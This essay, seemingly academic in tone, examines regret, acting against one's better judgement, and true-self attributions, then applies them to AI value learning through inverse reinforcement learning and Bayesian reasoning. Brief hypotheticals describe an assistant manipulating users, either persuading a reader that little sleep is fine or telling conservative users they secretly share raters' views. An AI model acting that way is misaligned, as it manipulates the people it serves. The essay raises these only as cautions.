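Her doubts about gladness therefore don't automatically apply to regret. She also discusses a more cautious principle, on which a person should do something if they would reasonably be glad to have done it and reasonably regret not doing it. The cases of the deaf baby and the fourteen-year-old don't refute this principle, because the person in each case will be glad whatever they choose, so it doesn't apply. It does apply to the late-night reader, who will be glad if they sleep and sorry if they stay up. But a single reasonable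 aversion of the right kind could still refute it as a general rule.

In *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret*, Howard discusses patients with recurrent lymphoma who underwent very strong chemotherapy and a transplant of their own stem cells. Beforehand, they often said they had no choice, because they saw death as the only alternative. Afterwards, a significant number said they would not consent again. Some may have had a reasonable aversion to a treatment that was still best for them. Others may have discovered that the suffering was worse than they could have imagined, and that palliative care would have been better. We can't tell which is true of a patient from their saying that they regret the treatment.

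### Regret after life-changing choices

Howard asks what the next patient should make of these regrets. The pain of regret is a reason to avoid it, but that pain matters little compared with a chance of survival. Regret can also point to an ordinary mistake. If 80% of the people who buy a certain car regret it, a buyer should find out why. Suppose the reason is that the car loses value quickly. If the buyer has already taken that into account, or doesn't care about it, the other owners' regret gives them no further reason against buying. Under what Howard calls the Transparency of Regret Principle, expected regret should count against a decision only insofar as it points to something the person already counts against it.

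Howard thinks the principle fails for what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences. People can't know what these are like until they have them, and the experiences change what people care about. Howard gives the small example of tasting a very expensive wine, which was delicious but left her unable to enjoy the cheap wine she used to like. She regrets drinking it, but she thinks she took a risk that turned out badly, not that she made a mistake at the time.

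Other people's regret gives the patient reason to doubt how much she knows. Survival matters most to her now, but it may not after the treatment. She may also be wrong to think that her earlier chemotherapy has taught her what the pain will be like. She can take all this seriously and still choose the treatment. Howard thinks it is rational for her to take it into account, and that the decision remains hers because she is the one who will look back on having made it.

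Howard and Harman can both be right. Harman denies that people's future preferences always settle what they should prefer now. Howard's argument doesn't need those preferences to settle anything, because she treats expected regret as information about how a person might change.

*When should we regret?* takes the stricter position that people should ignore possible regret when they face a transformative choice, because they can't know how they will feel. Howard's position is more convincing. A patient who hears that many others regretted the treatment has learned something, even though she can't tell whether she will be one of them.

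This kind of information is easy to misuse. Anti-abortion campaigners argue that many women bitterly regret having abortions, and in a 2007 US Supreme Court case Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that some women surely do, while admitting that he had found no reliable data. Howard says the evidence has not supported the claim that a substantial number of women regret it. Even accurate figures would not justify taking the decision away from the person who faces it. Howard points out that if the risk of regret were all that mattered, a doctor, judge or legislator could decide for the patient. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant with good statistics could also make the decision.

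Some changes in a person make their later regret irrelevant to what they should do beforehand. Hinchman imagines someone who is about to join a cult that will make them hate their parents. They plan to spend a week with their parents first, to show their love. They expect the cult to make them regret this visit permanently, but that is no reason to cancel it. Hinchman thinks more ordinary changes can be irrelevant in the same way. A young couple may expect to see the suburbs differently once they have children, without thinking their new values will be better than their present ones. The late-night reader's morning view has some authority because they care about the same things at seven as they did at dinner and now know how the night went, not merely because it comes later.

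### Which regrets are good evidence

*When should we regret?* offers a useful test for regret over past choices. Regret is appropriate only if the choice was unjustified at the time, given the person's values and the reasons available to them. David, who knows he gets drunk quickly and then behaves badly, orders a strong cocktail on a first date against his better judgement. His regret the next morning passes the test. An adventurous diner who tries an unfamiliar dish and gets sick should resist regretting it, because she had good reasons to try it and no way of knowing it would make her sick.

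The test is too strict if the aim is to learn what someone values today. The essay also describes Kim, who is 48 and enjoyed investment banking until recently. She now wants to be an environmental activist and wishes she had never studied economics. According to the essay, she should not judge her younger self by values she acquired later. Although her regret is no evidence of a lapse at eighteen, it is good evidence of what she cares about now, and an assistant helping her look for a new job should take it into account.

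White (2017), in *Revelatory Regret and the Standpoint of the Agent*, gives reasons to be wary of regret as a guide to where a person stands, especially regret they only expect to feel. People can be mistaken about what they value, and they change. A researcher who expects to regret publishing too little might spend more time writing, then later regret the hours they didn't spend with their family. Felt regret can also vary with circumstances. Staying late to finish an article may seem wise when it leads to a fellowship but foolish once a relationship has suffered. White still thinks felt regret is often more revealing, because expected regret tends to follow from what people already believe about themselves.

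Howard adds that regret may be more reliable than satisfaction. People adapt very well to how things turn out and tend to protect themselves from self-blame, so if they still consistently regret a choice, there is probably something seriously wrong with it. She calls this asymmetry underexplored in psychology, so for now it is a reasonable guess. People's errors in predicting and reporting regret could weaken it.

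Regret is most reliable as evidence of a lapse when the person could have known the choice was bad, by standards they held beforehand and still hold. It is stronger evidence if it recurs and if the choice itself hasn't changed what they care about. Someone who plans every evening to stop reading at eleven, and regrets every morning that they didn't, meets all these conditions. David meets all of them except recurrence. The lymphoma patients don't clearly meet them, but their regret could still help the next patient see what is uncertain about her decision.

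White's main example is a different kind of regret. Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, believes a romance with his colleague Miss Kenton would be beneath the dignity of his profession. He ignores her hints, and she marries someone else. Years later, she admits she has imagined the life they might have shared, and his heart breaks. Stevens did what he judged best, so he has no lapse to regret. On White's reading, his regret reveals, even to him, that he cared about her in a way his judgement had left out.

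## The case for trusting the lapse over the judgement it breaks

If Stevens had broken down and told Miss Kenton how he felt, he would have acted against his better judgement and probably felt ashamed afterwards. But the outburst would have been a better guide to what he valued than either his judgement or his shame. Some philosophers go further and argue that a lapse like this can be more rational than following one's judgement.

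### One more belief

A person who acts against their better judgement may still be doing what they have most reason to do, if their action responds to reasons their judgement missed. Robert Audi and Alison McIntyre raised this possibility in 1990, and Nomy Arpaly developed it in 2000. "An agent's best judgment is just another belief," Arpaly writes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their argument, nothing guarantees that this judgement is sound, because the person may have overlooked a reason, dismissed it wrongly or given it too little weight.

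Arpaly's example is Emily, who has always thought that she should do a doctorate in chemistry. As the years pass she feels more restless, sadder and less motivated, but when she reconsiders from time to time, she discounts these feelings and concludes that she should persevere. In fact her talents don't suit chemistry, and the people who thrive on the programme are very different from her. One day she quits on impulse. Quitting conflicts with her belief that she should stay, but it fits many more of her other beliefs and desires. Arpaly concludes that Emily acts rationally, even though Emily herself may find her decision inexplicable.

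Suppose Emily feels guilty the following week and tells an assistant that she has thrown away her career. An assistant that trusted her guilt would conclude that she values a chemistry doctorate, and might offer to draft a letter asking for her place back. Her messages from the previous two years would be better evidence, but an assistant that treated low moods as noise would discount them, just as Emily did.

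The best-known example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, which the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed in 1974. Huck, a boy running away from an abusive home, is travelling downriver on a raft with Jim, who is escaping slavery. Huck comes to think that he is wronging Miss Watson, Jim's legal owner, and sets off in a canoe to turn him in. When he meets two slave hunters, he finds he can't do it. He tells them that the man on the raft is white, then keeps them away by lying that his father has smallpox. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder called this inverse akrasia, doing the right thing for the right reasons while judging it wrong. Huck's judgement relied mainly on Miss Watson's property rights and ignored his affection for Jim.

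Afterwards Huck feels "bad and low". His remorse meets most of the conditions for good evidence of a lapse, since he knew what he was doing and broke a standard he held beforehand and still holds. A system that learned from it would conclude that Huck values returning people to slavery but has poor self-control. Next time, it might remind him of his duty before he lapsed.

Huck asks himself whether he would feel better if he had given Jim up and decides that he would feel just as bad, which such a system would miss. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely when the first is true. If Huck would feel remorse whatever he did, his remorse doesn't help us work out which choice was better by his own standards. Harman's parents are the opposite case, since they would be glad whatever they decided about the implant. An assistant could learn more by asking Huck how he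 would have felt if he had done the opposite.

### Did Huck really think he was doing wrong?

Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, argues that Huck is not akratic. Twain added some lines to this episode for the readings he gave on his world tour of 1895 and 1896. As Huck paddles away, Jim calls out how much he trusts him, and in the reading version Huck then says that he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". So when he meets the slave hunters, he has no settled judgement to act against. But he has plausibly broken two resolutions. He broke his promise to Jim not to tell when he set out to tell, and he broke his resolution to tell when he met the slave hunters and didn't. Counting broken resolutions would give both the same weight, though only breaking the second saved Jim.

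Arpaly thinks that Huck has no idea, anywhere in his mind, that he is doing right. Holton calls this moral blindsight, after the condition in which people avoid obstacles without being aware of seeing them. The philosopher Zoë Johnson King objects that if someone has no idea they are doing a certain kind of thing, they do it by accident. If Huck saved Jim by accident, we could hardly learn from it what he values. Holton answers with the example of cyclists, who briefly steer the opposite way in order to turn. Most have no idea that they do this, but they do it reliably because they have learned to, so it is no accident. People can therefore respond to a reason without knowing it.

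Even so, Holton thinks moral blindsight is rare. People like to think well of themselves, so someone who acts for good reasons will usually notice those reasons. He also thinks that sympathy tends to produce moral beliefs directly, much as seeing something makes people believe it is there. Arpaly and Schroeder's other examples don't persuade him. One is Oskar Schindler as portrayed in Steven Spielberg's film, who they say treats his efforts to save Jewish workers as weakness of will. Holton goes back to Thomas Keneally's book, which draws on interviews with people who worked for Schindler, and finds a man who knew he was doing what morality required.

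If Holton is right, a person in Huck's position will usually have some inkling of what their judgement has left out, and asking them might reveal it. An assistant could ask Emily what she would miss about chemistry, for example, instead of deciding that she doesn't belong there.

Holton accepts that people often do the right thing against a mistaken judgement, but they may do it out of fear, inattention or a habit of going along with others. A boy who kept quiet about Jim only because armed strangers frightened him would have done the right thing without showing that he cared about Jim. To learn from a lapse, we need to know what it depended on. If Huck would have kept quiet about anyone, his silence is little evidence that he cares about Jim in particular. If the late-night reader stays up for novels but puts the phone down when there is only news, they are probably responding to something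 in novels. If they stay up for anything on the screen, the lapse is much weaker evidence that they value reading.

### Two ways out of a conflict

Philosophers who hold the traditional view that akrasia is irrational can accept everything Arpaly says about Emily's prospects. They reply that, however well quitting turns out, her reasoning has the same fault as that of Anna, who kept reading when she thought she should be asleep. They need only claim that a person's own conclusion has a special role in their reasoning, not that Emily's judgement was correct.

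This reply matters less to an assistant trying to learn what Emily values than to someone assessing her reasoning. But it shows a limit to the argument, which Arpaly accepts. Nobody can use "act against your better judgement" as advice, because once Emily is convinced that quitting is better, quitting no longer goes against her judgement.

In *Rational requirements and 'rational' akrasia*, Hinchman (2012) tries to keep what is right on both sides by distinguishing two readings of the rule that people should follow their better judgement.

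- **Narrow:** If you judge that you ought to do something, rationality requires you to intend to do it.
- **Wide:** Rationality requires that, if you judge that you ought to do something, you intend to do it.

On the narrow reading, Emily's judgement that she ought to stay requires her to intend to stay, however bad the judgement is. The wide reading only rules out judging that she ought to stay while not intending to, which she can avoid either by resolving to stay or by giving up the judgement. Hinchman thinks akrasia is always irrational, but that failing to follow a judgement can be a good reason to abandon it, when the failure gives the person reasonable grounds to mistrust the judgement. Abandoning it through forgetfulness, confusion or sheer perversity doesn't count as reasoning.

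Emily's case is hard to tell apart from that of Ben, who decided at midnight that his novel would help him write better reports. If Emily now decides that she was right to quit, both of them will have changed their judgement to fit what they wanted to do. But Emily's reluctance grew over years, and she can check it against facts about her abilities and the people around her, whereas Ben came up with his excuse while he was holding the novel. A new judgement deserves more trust if the person still accepts it when the temptation has gone. So if the late-night reader has broken an eleven o'clock limit every night for three weeks, an assistant might ask one afternoon whether eleven is the right time before it offers a stricter lock.

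### What makes something a care

Arpaly and Schroeder think that readers take Huck's lie as a sign that he is "a boy with his heart in the right place". To use a lapse as evidence in this way, we need some account of what it is to have something at heart. Chandra Sripada offered one in 2016, which Rudy-Hiller, in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, sets out before criticising the use Sripada makes of it. On this account, a person's real self consists of their cares, and someone cares about a thing if they have four dispositions towards it:

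- They have desires concerning it for its own sake.
- They are committed to keeping those desires alive if they begin to fade.
- They tend to judge it favourably.
- Their emotions rise and fall with how it fares.

Frankfurt and Watson look for what a person identifies with or would stand by on reflection. Sripada requires neither. He holds that a person has a care if and only if they have these dispositions, even if they disown the care or sincerely claim one they lack. Emily may well not care about her doctorate, even if she sincerely says she does. She still judges it worthwhile, but her desire for it is fading and the work makes her sad.

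Guilt and regret count as evidence on this account because they can be signs of the fourth disposition, but they need support from the other three. Reading until two is also evidence that needs support, because it shows a strong desire to read, which is at most part of the first disposition. The second disposition is especially useful for telling a care from a craving. Someone who loves novels would be troubled to find that novels had begun to bore them, and might look for a better one. Someone who scrolls through short videos until two might be relieved if the videos lost their appeal.

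Sripada also allows that a person's cares can conflict, so a lapse and the judgement it breaks can both express something the person cares about. The late-night reader may care both about novels and about being rested. If so, an assistant couldn't work out which care is the real one, because both are.

### Obeying a judgement that isn't one's own

If people can act on what they care about against their judgement, they can also do the reverse. Rudy-Hiller uses the term "inverse enkrasia", from the Greek word for self-control, for cases where someone does wrong by following a mistaken judgement that, unknown to them, goes against what they really care about. He imagines a Huck who is just like Twain's but overcomes his reluctance and turns Jim in. He also extends Sripada's example of a man from a puritanical background who wrongly thinks he cares about sexual propriety, imagining that the man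 rudely rejects a charming acquaintance's gentle advances. A third example is a habitually generous young admirer of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness. She notices that her conduct doesn't match her philosophy and scornfully refuses to help a local charity.

Rudy-Hiller uses these cases to argue that blame doesn't require an action to reveal who someone really is. Sripada holds that people are morally responsible for an action only if it expresses one of their cares. But the Huck who turns Jim in seems blameworthy, even though his action is assumed to express none of his cares. On Rudy-Hiller's view, it is enough that the person took something, on that occasion, to be a sufficient reason for treating another person badly.

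None of this refutes Sripada's account of caring, because a person can be to blame for an action that is a poor guide to what they care about. Anyone trying to learn people's values should separate the question of blame from the question of what the person cares about. The cases also count against trusting people's choices whenever their judgement agrees. The Huck who turns Jim in does what he thinks best. An economist who relied on his choice and a follower of Watson who relied on his judgement would reach the same wrong conclusion about what he values.

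Critics might reply that these people must care at least a little about what they do. Rudy-Hiller answers that a norm someone has absorbed from their upbringing can move them without their caring about what it prescribes. Sripada himself suggests that the puritanical man might care about pleasing his family and church. Rudy-Hiller sets this aside because we can redescribe almost any action as expressing some care. Even Frankfurt's unwilling addict presumably cares about pleasure. That answer is fair in an argument about blame, but an assistant would need to know whether the man cares about pleasing his family. If he mainly wants to avoid hurting his parents, he may need more help with a difficult conversation than with his views on sex.

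These examples also have an advantage over real life, because their authors can tell us what the characters care about. An observer who has only someone's words and actions must decide which to believe.

### Observers find the values they approve of

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied how people make this decision by asking about the "true self", the deepest and most essential part of a person. In their first study, 130 participants read about people who had changed for the better or for the worse, and said whether each change came from the true self, from a surface self shaped by society, or from neither. They were more likely to attribute a change to the true self when it was for the better. In the second study, 201 participants read about changes that either liberals or conservatives would welcome, and tended to see the true self in changes that suited their own politics.

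Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of four bad ones and 1.46 of four neutral ones, such as a switch to another kind of computer. In a story about alcoholism, about 65% saw the true self in a change for the better and 35% in a change for the worse. The tendency has exceptions, such as a story about a boss in which 59% saw the true self in the change for the worse and 44% in the change for the better.

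The political result was much stronger than in the original study. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how far something deep within the person had always been calling them to make the change. The liberal changes included becoming less sexist, and the conservative ones included becoming religious.

| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
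| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

These stories are about people who change over time, whereas a lapse involves a conflict at a single moment. The third study by Newman and colleagues, which Lee and Feldman did not repeat, is closer to a lapse. Some participants read about a man who felt a strong distaste for homosexuality but concluded on reflection that it was acceptable. Others read about a man who desired other men but concluded on reflection that homosexuality was wrong. Liberals tended to see the true self in the accepting belief and not in the disapproving one, and conservatives tended to do the opposite, so neither group consistently identified the true self with reflection or with feeling.

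*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reports an experiment with a story loosely based on Huck. Some of the 54 students read about a man who believes in racial discrimination but sometimes gives in to a pull towards equality. The others read about a man who believes in equality but sometimes gives in to a pull towards discrimination. Both men wish the pull would go away. The students rated whether the man "actually values" what he is drawn to, from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement). They agreed more when the pull was towards equality (an average of 4.41) than when it was towards discrimination (6.63), even though the two groups gave similar ratings of how far the man's beliefs and feelings drew him that way.

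The pattern is better supported than the true-self explanation for it. In a later experiment with 570 people, Newman and colleagues told participants in advance that a man was good or evil deep down. This shifted their judgements overall, but their answers about what he valued differed by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

These experiments measure what observers think, so they can't show that Huck doesn't care about Jim. Twain gives good evidence that he does, in their long companionship and trust. But the experiments do give philosophers a reason to check their confidence about the example. Anyone who thinks Huck's lapse reveals his values should also consider the man who believes in equality but lapses into discrimination. If that man's lapses don't reveal his values, he must differ from Huck in some way besides our preferring what Huck did.

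The same problem could affect an AI system that learned from human labels. Suppose developers paid people to read users' conflicting messages and mark which ones expressed the user's real values. If the raters were like Lee and Feldman's, with nearly twice as many liberals as conservatives, the labels would probably lean liberal. The system could then learn to tell conservative users that deep down they agreed with the raters. Developers might have good moral reasons to make an assistant refuse to help Huck turn Jim in, but those reasons don't depend on knowing what Huck cares about.

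Raters could judge separately whether an action was good and whether the person cared about what it served, using signs of caring, like Sripada's, that don't depend on the rater's approval. Developers could also give some raters the same story with the belief and the impulse swapped. If liberal and conservative raters disagreed about the user's values in both versions, with each side choosing what it approved of, the labels would be recording the raters' values.

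## The case that regret counts only if we decide it does

Sripada's signs of caring may be good ones, but the late-night reader's behaviour gives a developer no reason to use them instead of the reading history or the morning complaints. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved mathematically that even if we knew everything about how someone behaves, we couldn't rule out any account of what they value without an assumption about how people get from what they value to what they do. Regret can supply such an assumption, but only if we decide to treat it as truthful.

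### The planner and the reward

The result concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward and a planner. The reward, *R*, assigns a number to every action in every situation, showing how much the person values it. The planner, *p*, turns those values into behaviour, so it includes the person's good sense as well as their haste, forgetfulness and weakness of will. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, *π* = *p*(*R*), which specifies what the person would do in each situation.

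An assistant that knew the late-night reader's whole policy, *π*, could predict that they will read at midnight and say at seven that they wish they hadn't. The complaint is part of the policy too, because speaking is a behavior. To learn the reader's values, the assistant would have to infer *p* and *R* from *π*, and many pairs of *p* and *R* fit the same policy.

- The reader could be fully rational, always taking the action with the highest reward. Give one point to whatever they actually do in each situation and nothing to the alternatives. They now value reading at midnight, and they value complaining at seven for its own sake.
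- The reader could be fully anti-rational, always taking the action with the lowest reward. Deduct a point for whatever they actually do. They now value putting the phone down and keeping quiet in the morning, and fail at both every time.
- The reader could have a planner that ignores the reward and produces the same behaviour regardless. They could then value sleep, novels or nothing.

The anti-rational reader is the rational one with both the planner and the reward negated. If −*p* is the planner that treats any reward as *p* would treat its opposite, then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). Nobody would seriously describe the reader in any of these ways, but more observation can't rule them out, because each pair of planner and reward predicts everything the reader does, including their answers to any question.

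Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that we cannot derive how things ought to be from how they are without a further premise. It also matters in practice, because if the reward could be anything, then whatever an assistant does, its regret under some reward is at least half the worst possible. Here "regret" is the machine-learning term for how far a decision falls short of the best available one, not a feeling.

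Some ambiguity about what people value remains even if we assume they are rational. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that researchers often resolve it by assuming they know the value of one action in each situation. If that value is wrong, their model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when circumstances change. Watching people in sufficiently different environments can help with this ambiguity but not with Armstrong and Mindermann's, because an anti-rational person with the opposite values would behave identically in every environment.

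In an informal version of the argument, Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. Perhaps the machine wants to press the first button and the switch overrides it, as coercive brain surgery might. Perhaps it always wanted to press the second, and the switch frees it from something like a social obligation. Or the switch may change what it enjoys. Something similar happens to the late-night reader at about midnight. The novel may overpower their wish to sleep, the late hour may free them from other people's demands, or they may simply want different things at different times of day.

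### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that we can't solve the problem by choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data. They measure the complexity of a planner *p* and reward *R* by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. For any pair that fits, applying *p* to *R* yields the policy in one short step, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few lines of code can also turn the policy into any of the three odd pairs, so those are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to a program's length, so simplicity can barely distinguish a sensible account of the reader from its opposite.

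Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible account is more complex than the odd ones. It has to specify how biased people are in each situation and explain, for example, why hearing an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to include a position on what is rational where people disagree, as they do between cultures and sometimes with their own earlier answers.

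This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A sensible account may be complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program that generates it might work through the person's real values and weaknesses. Physics has a similar problem. Someone could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that happens, yet physicists don't conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws. But physicists mainly want to predict events, and an assistant that knows the reader's policy can already predict what the reader will do. Even if simplicity led the assistant to the real workings of the reader's mind, it would still have to decide which parts to serve and which to help the reader overcome.

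Examining a person's reasoning as well as her behavior leads to the same difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, with a very strong hand, who can lose only if her opponent Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he does have them. The two rewards are exact opposites here. If we could read Alice's reasoning as a program, we might see which one she was pursuing, but only if we already knew what each part of the program represented.

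People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, since they couldn't have learned to do this from observation alone. Each of the other positions also makes a normative assumption. Economists who infer preferences from choices assume that people choose almost rationally, Watson trusts what a person would say in a cool moment, and Sripada trusts four dispositions. Having to choose an assumption doesn't make every choice equally good, but the reasons for choosing one have to include views about what matters in a person's life.

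### A sword and an iPhone

Armstrong has explored one such assumption, that people's expressions of regret are truthful. In his example, a person receives either a sword or an iPhone, with equal probability, and then says "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". We observe that they say they are happy with the sword and unhappy with the iPhone. Their reward depends on four numbers, any of which can be negative:

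- *α* is how much more they value having the sword than having the iPhone.
- *β* is how much more they value saying "happy" than saying "unhappy", whatever the gift.
- *γ* is added to *β* if they have the sword.
- *δ* is added to *β* if they have the iPhone.

With the sword in hand, saying "happy" is therefore worth *β* + *γ* more than saying "unhappy". With the iPhone, it is worth *β* + *δ* more. A fully rational person will behave as we observed only if the first sum is at least zero and the second is at most zero. For a fully anti-rational person, it is the other way round. Rearranging gives:

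- Rational: *γ* ≥ −*β* ≥ *δ*
- Anti-rational: *γ* ≤ −*β* ≤ *δ*

Neither line contains *α*, so we can't infer which gift the person wants from what they say about the gifts. For instance, if *β* is 0, *γ* is 1 and *δ* is −1, the person is rational and likes saying they are happy about swords and unhappy about iPhones. They might still much prefer to own the iPhone.

If we also assume that the regret is truthful, then someone who says they are unhappy with the iPhone values the sword at least as much, so *α* ≥ 0. That is what we wanted to know, but it comes entirely from the assumption. Both lines remain possible, each now restricted to *α* ≥ 0. The person may be rational, or they may be an anti-rational person who wants the sword, wants to lie about wanting it, and fails to lie every time.

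Armstrong then lets the person do something that changes their chance of getting the sword. Someone who tries to get it and then says they are happy with it looks rational, while someone who tries to avoid it and then says the same looks anti-rational. The person could also be rational about getting gifts and anti-rational about describing them, but that requires a more complex planner, so we can now use simplicity to choose between explanations. If people's efforts match their stated regrets across many versions of the experiment, the best explanation is that they are mostly rational.

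If the late-night reader's regret is accurate, they value sleep more than reading, yet they act against that preference every midnight. If Armstrong's two planners were the only options, we would have to call the reader anti-rational at bedtime, even though they presumably catch trains and pay bills like anyone else. It is much more believable that their planner is mostly sensible but gives too much weight to whatever is close at hand, though that is a further assumption.

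In a follow-up, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong suggests that regretting a choice, rather than its outcome, helps people see themselves as partly irrational. In his terms, regret over a choice is evidence about the planner, while regret over an outcome is evidence about the reward.

### When the assumption fails

Armstrong has doubts about his own proposal. Someone who tells a beloved but formal aunt that they are delighted with her present may not mean it, and might say something different in private. So the assumption holds only in some contexts, and fully describing those contexts would be long and complicated. That undoes much of the progress, because simplicity helped only while the rule about regret was simple.

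His other doubt is that a system relying on this assumption alone would become a regret-minimiser. It could reduce the late-night reader's regret by helping them get to bed, but also by persuading them that five hours' sleep is plenty. It might also discourage them from applying for a hard job, to spare them the regret of being turned down. We would object to the last two, which shows that we hold other normative assumptions as well.

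Armstrong thinks that asking people when their regret is genuine would help, but that the same problem would then apply to their answers, because people can be as mistaken or evasive about their regrets as about anything else. If other people check the answers, the checkers' biases affect the result instead.

Armstrong varies a standard experiment to show how much these judgements depend on a view of what matters. People who have just heard a high number, even an irrelevant one, tend to offer more for a product than people who have heard a low one. Almost everyone calls this a bias. Now suppose the seller insults some buyers and compliments others, and the insulted buyers offer less. Armstrong thinks this falls somewhere between a bias and a reasonable response. If the seller insults them on a worldwide broadcast, Armstrong would call their lower offers perfectly rational. The buyers' offers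 could be the same in all three cases, but we judge them differently depending on whether we think the cause is something a person could sensibly care about.

Armstrong also warns that regret, choices and stated preferences agree as well as they do only because people's lives are fairly ordinary. He compares this to a town whose only weather is bright sunshine and snowstorms. In that town, temperature, cloud cover and air pressure change together, so any of them can stand in for the others. Where the weather is more varied, they don't always change together, and one is no longer a reliable substitute for another.

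AI could make people's lives much less ordinary, and often we would want it to. Suppose an assistant did so much of the late-night reader's job that tiredness no longer harmed their work. The reader might still say they ought to sleep more, still read until three, and feel regret out of habit or not at all. Armstrong argues that the reader's words, actions and feelings would no longer measure the same thing, so asking which to follow would be the wrong question. We would first need a better account of what a person's values are.

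### How much one bad morning should count

In ordinary life, we can still ask how much a regret should change an assistant's estimate of what someone values, if we assume something about where regret comes from. Suppose the assistant starts with a 50% chance that the late-night reader values sleep more than reading. It puts the chance of reading late on a given night at 60% for someone who values sleep more and 90% for someone who doesn't. It puts the chance of regret after a late night at 70% for the first person and 20% for the second.

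The person reads late and regrets it. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21 for someone who values sleep more and 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09 for someone who doesn't. The probability that the person values sleep more is now 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.09), or 70%. The late night alone would have lowered it from 50% to 40%, so the regret raised it by more than the late night lowered it. If the person had said in the morning that they didn't regret reading late, the probability would have fallen to 20%.

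Now suppose the reader's colleagues all talk about their sleep and expect anyone who admits to a late night to sound sorry. People who value reading more will then express regret 60% of the time instead of 20%. The probability of their path becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.27, and the probability that the reader values sleep more is 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.27), or about 44%. Expressing regret is now almost no evidence that the reader values sleep more, though it was good evidence before.

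If we treat each night as independent evidence, we can multiply by the same numbers for each one, and a few more mornings would seem to settle the matter.

| Assumption about regret | After one regretted night | After five |
|---|---|---|
| It mostly follows values (70% against 20%) | 70% | 99% |
| A social norm produces it anyway (70% against 60%) | 44% | 22% |
| Either could be true, with even odds | 54% | 36% |

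After five mornings of the same regret, the assistant can be almost certain that the reader values sleep more, or fairly confident that they don't. In the last row, the first regret slightly raises the probability that the reader values sleep more, but by the fifth that probability has fallen well below where it began. Someone who values reading more and rarely complains is very unlikely to complain five times in a row, but someone who values reading more and complains out of politeness could easily do so. The repeated regrets are therefore partly evidence that the reader is following a norm of complaining, and each late night is still evidence that they value reading more.

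Repeated nights aren't independent evidence, because the same colleagues, upbringing and phone by the bed affect all of them. In the extreme case, where whatever made the person read and feel regret on Monday is certain to do so again every night, we learn no more from five nights than from one, and the answer stays at 70%. Recurring regret does make a passing mood a less likely explanation, but to rule out a norm, the assistant needs evidence from mornings in different circumstances. It would learn more from whether the reader still minds reading late when on holiday, away from their colleagues, or whether they are glad after an early night.

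These percentages are invented. Research on how well regret tracks bad decisions could improve them, but it couldn't determine all of them, because nobody can look up which people "really" value sleep more and count how often they complain. Whoever sets the 70% and the 20% has already decided what regret is a sign of, and so has a developer who trains an assistant on hindsight ratings.

### Learning from people who plan badly

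Before Armstrong and Mindermann published their result, other researchers had tried building people's weaknesses into the planner by hand. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A program could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

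Evans and colleagues modelled people who discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, which means dividing a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* sets how impatient they are. Someone like this may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, then switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. A "naive" person doesn't foresee such switches, so on the way to a vegetarian café they take the short route past a doughnut shop and end up going in. A "sophisticated" person foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it.

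In one test, the program's data covered three lunches. The person ate doughnuts twice and took the long route to the café once. A standard model infers that they prefer doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The program gave a 59% probability that they prefer the café, because the detour could be explained as a way of avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so that is close to an even split, but it still suggests that many of them did not assume people value most what they choose most.

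The program could reach this answer because its designers had decided that a person's real preference is the one without the discounting. Someone who trusts choices made in the moment would design it differently. Evans and colleagues also used other people's judgements as their standard, and acknowledged that the field needed alternatives to this.

Later work showed how badly a model can misjudge what people value when it doesn't account for their particular weakness. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone with nine days to finish a tedious task, who puts it off until the last day. After six days, a model that treats departures from the best plan as random noise puts a very high probability on her not caring about the task, while a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never does. The first model is wrong because it counts each idle day as separate evidence, when a single tendency to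 procrastinate explains them all.

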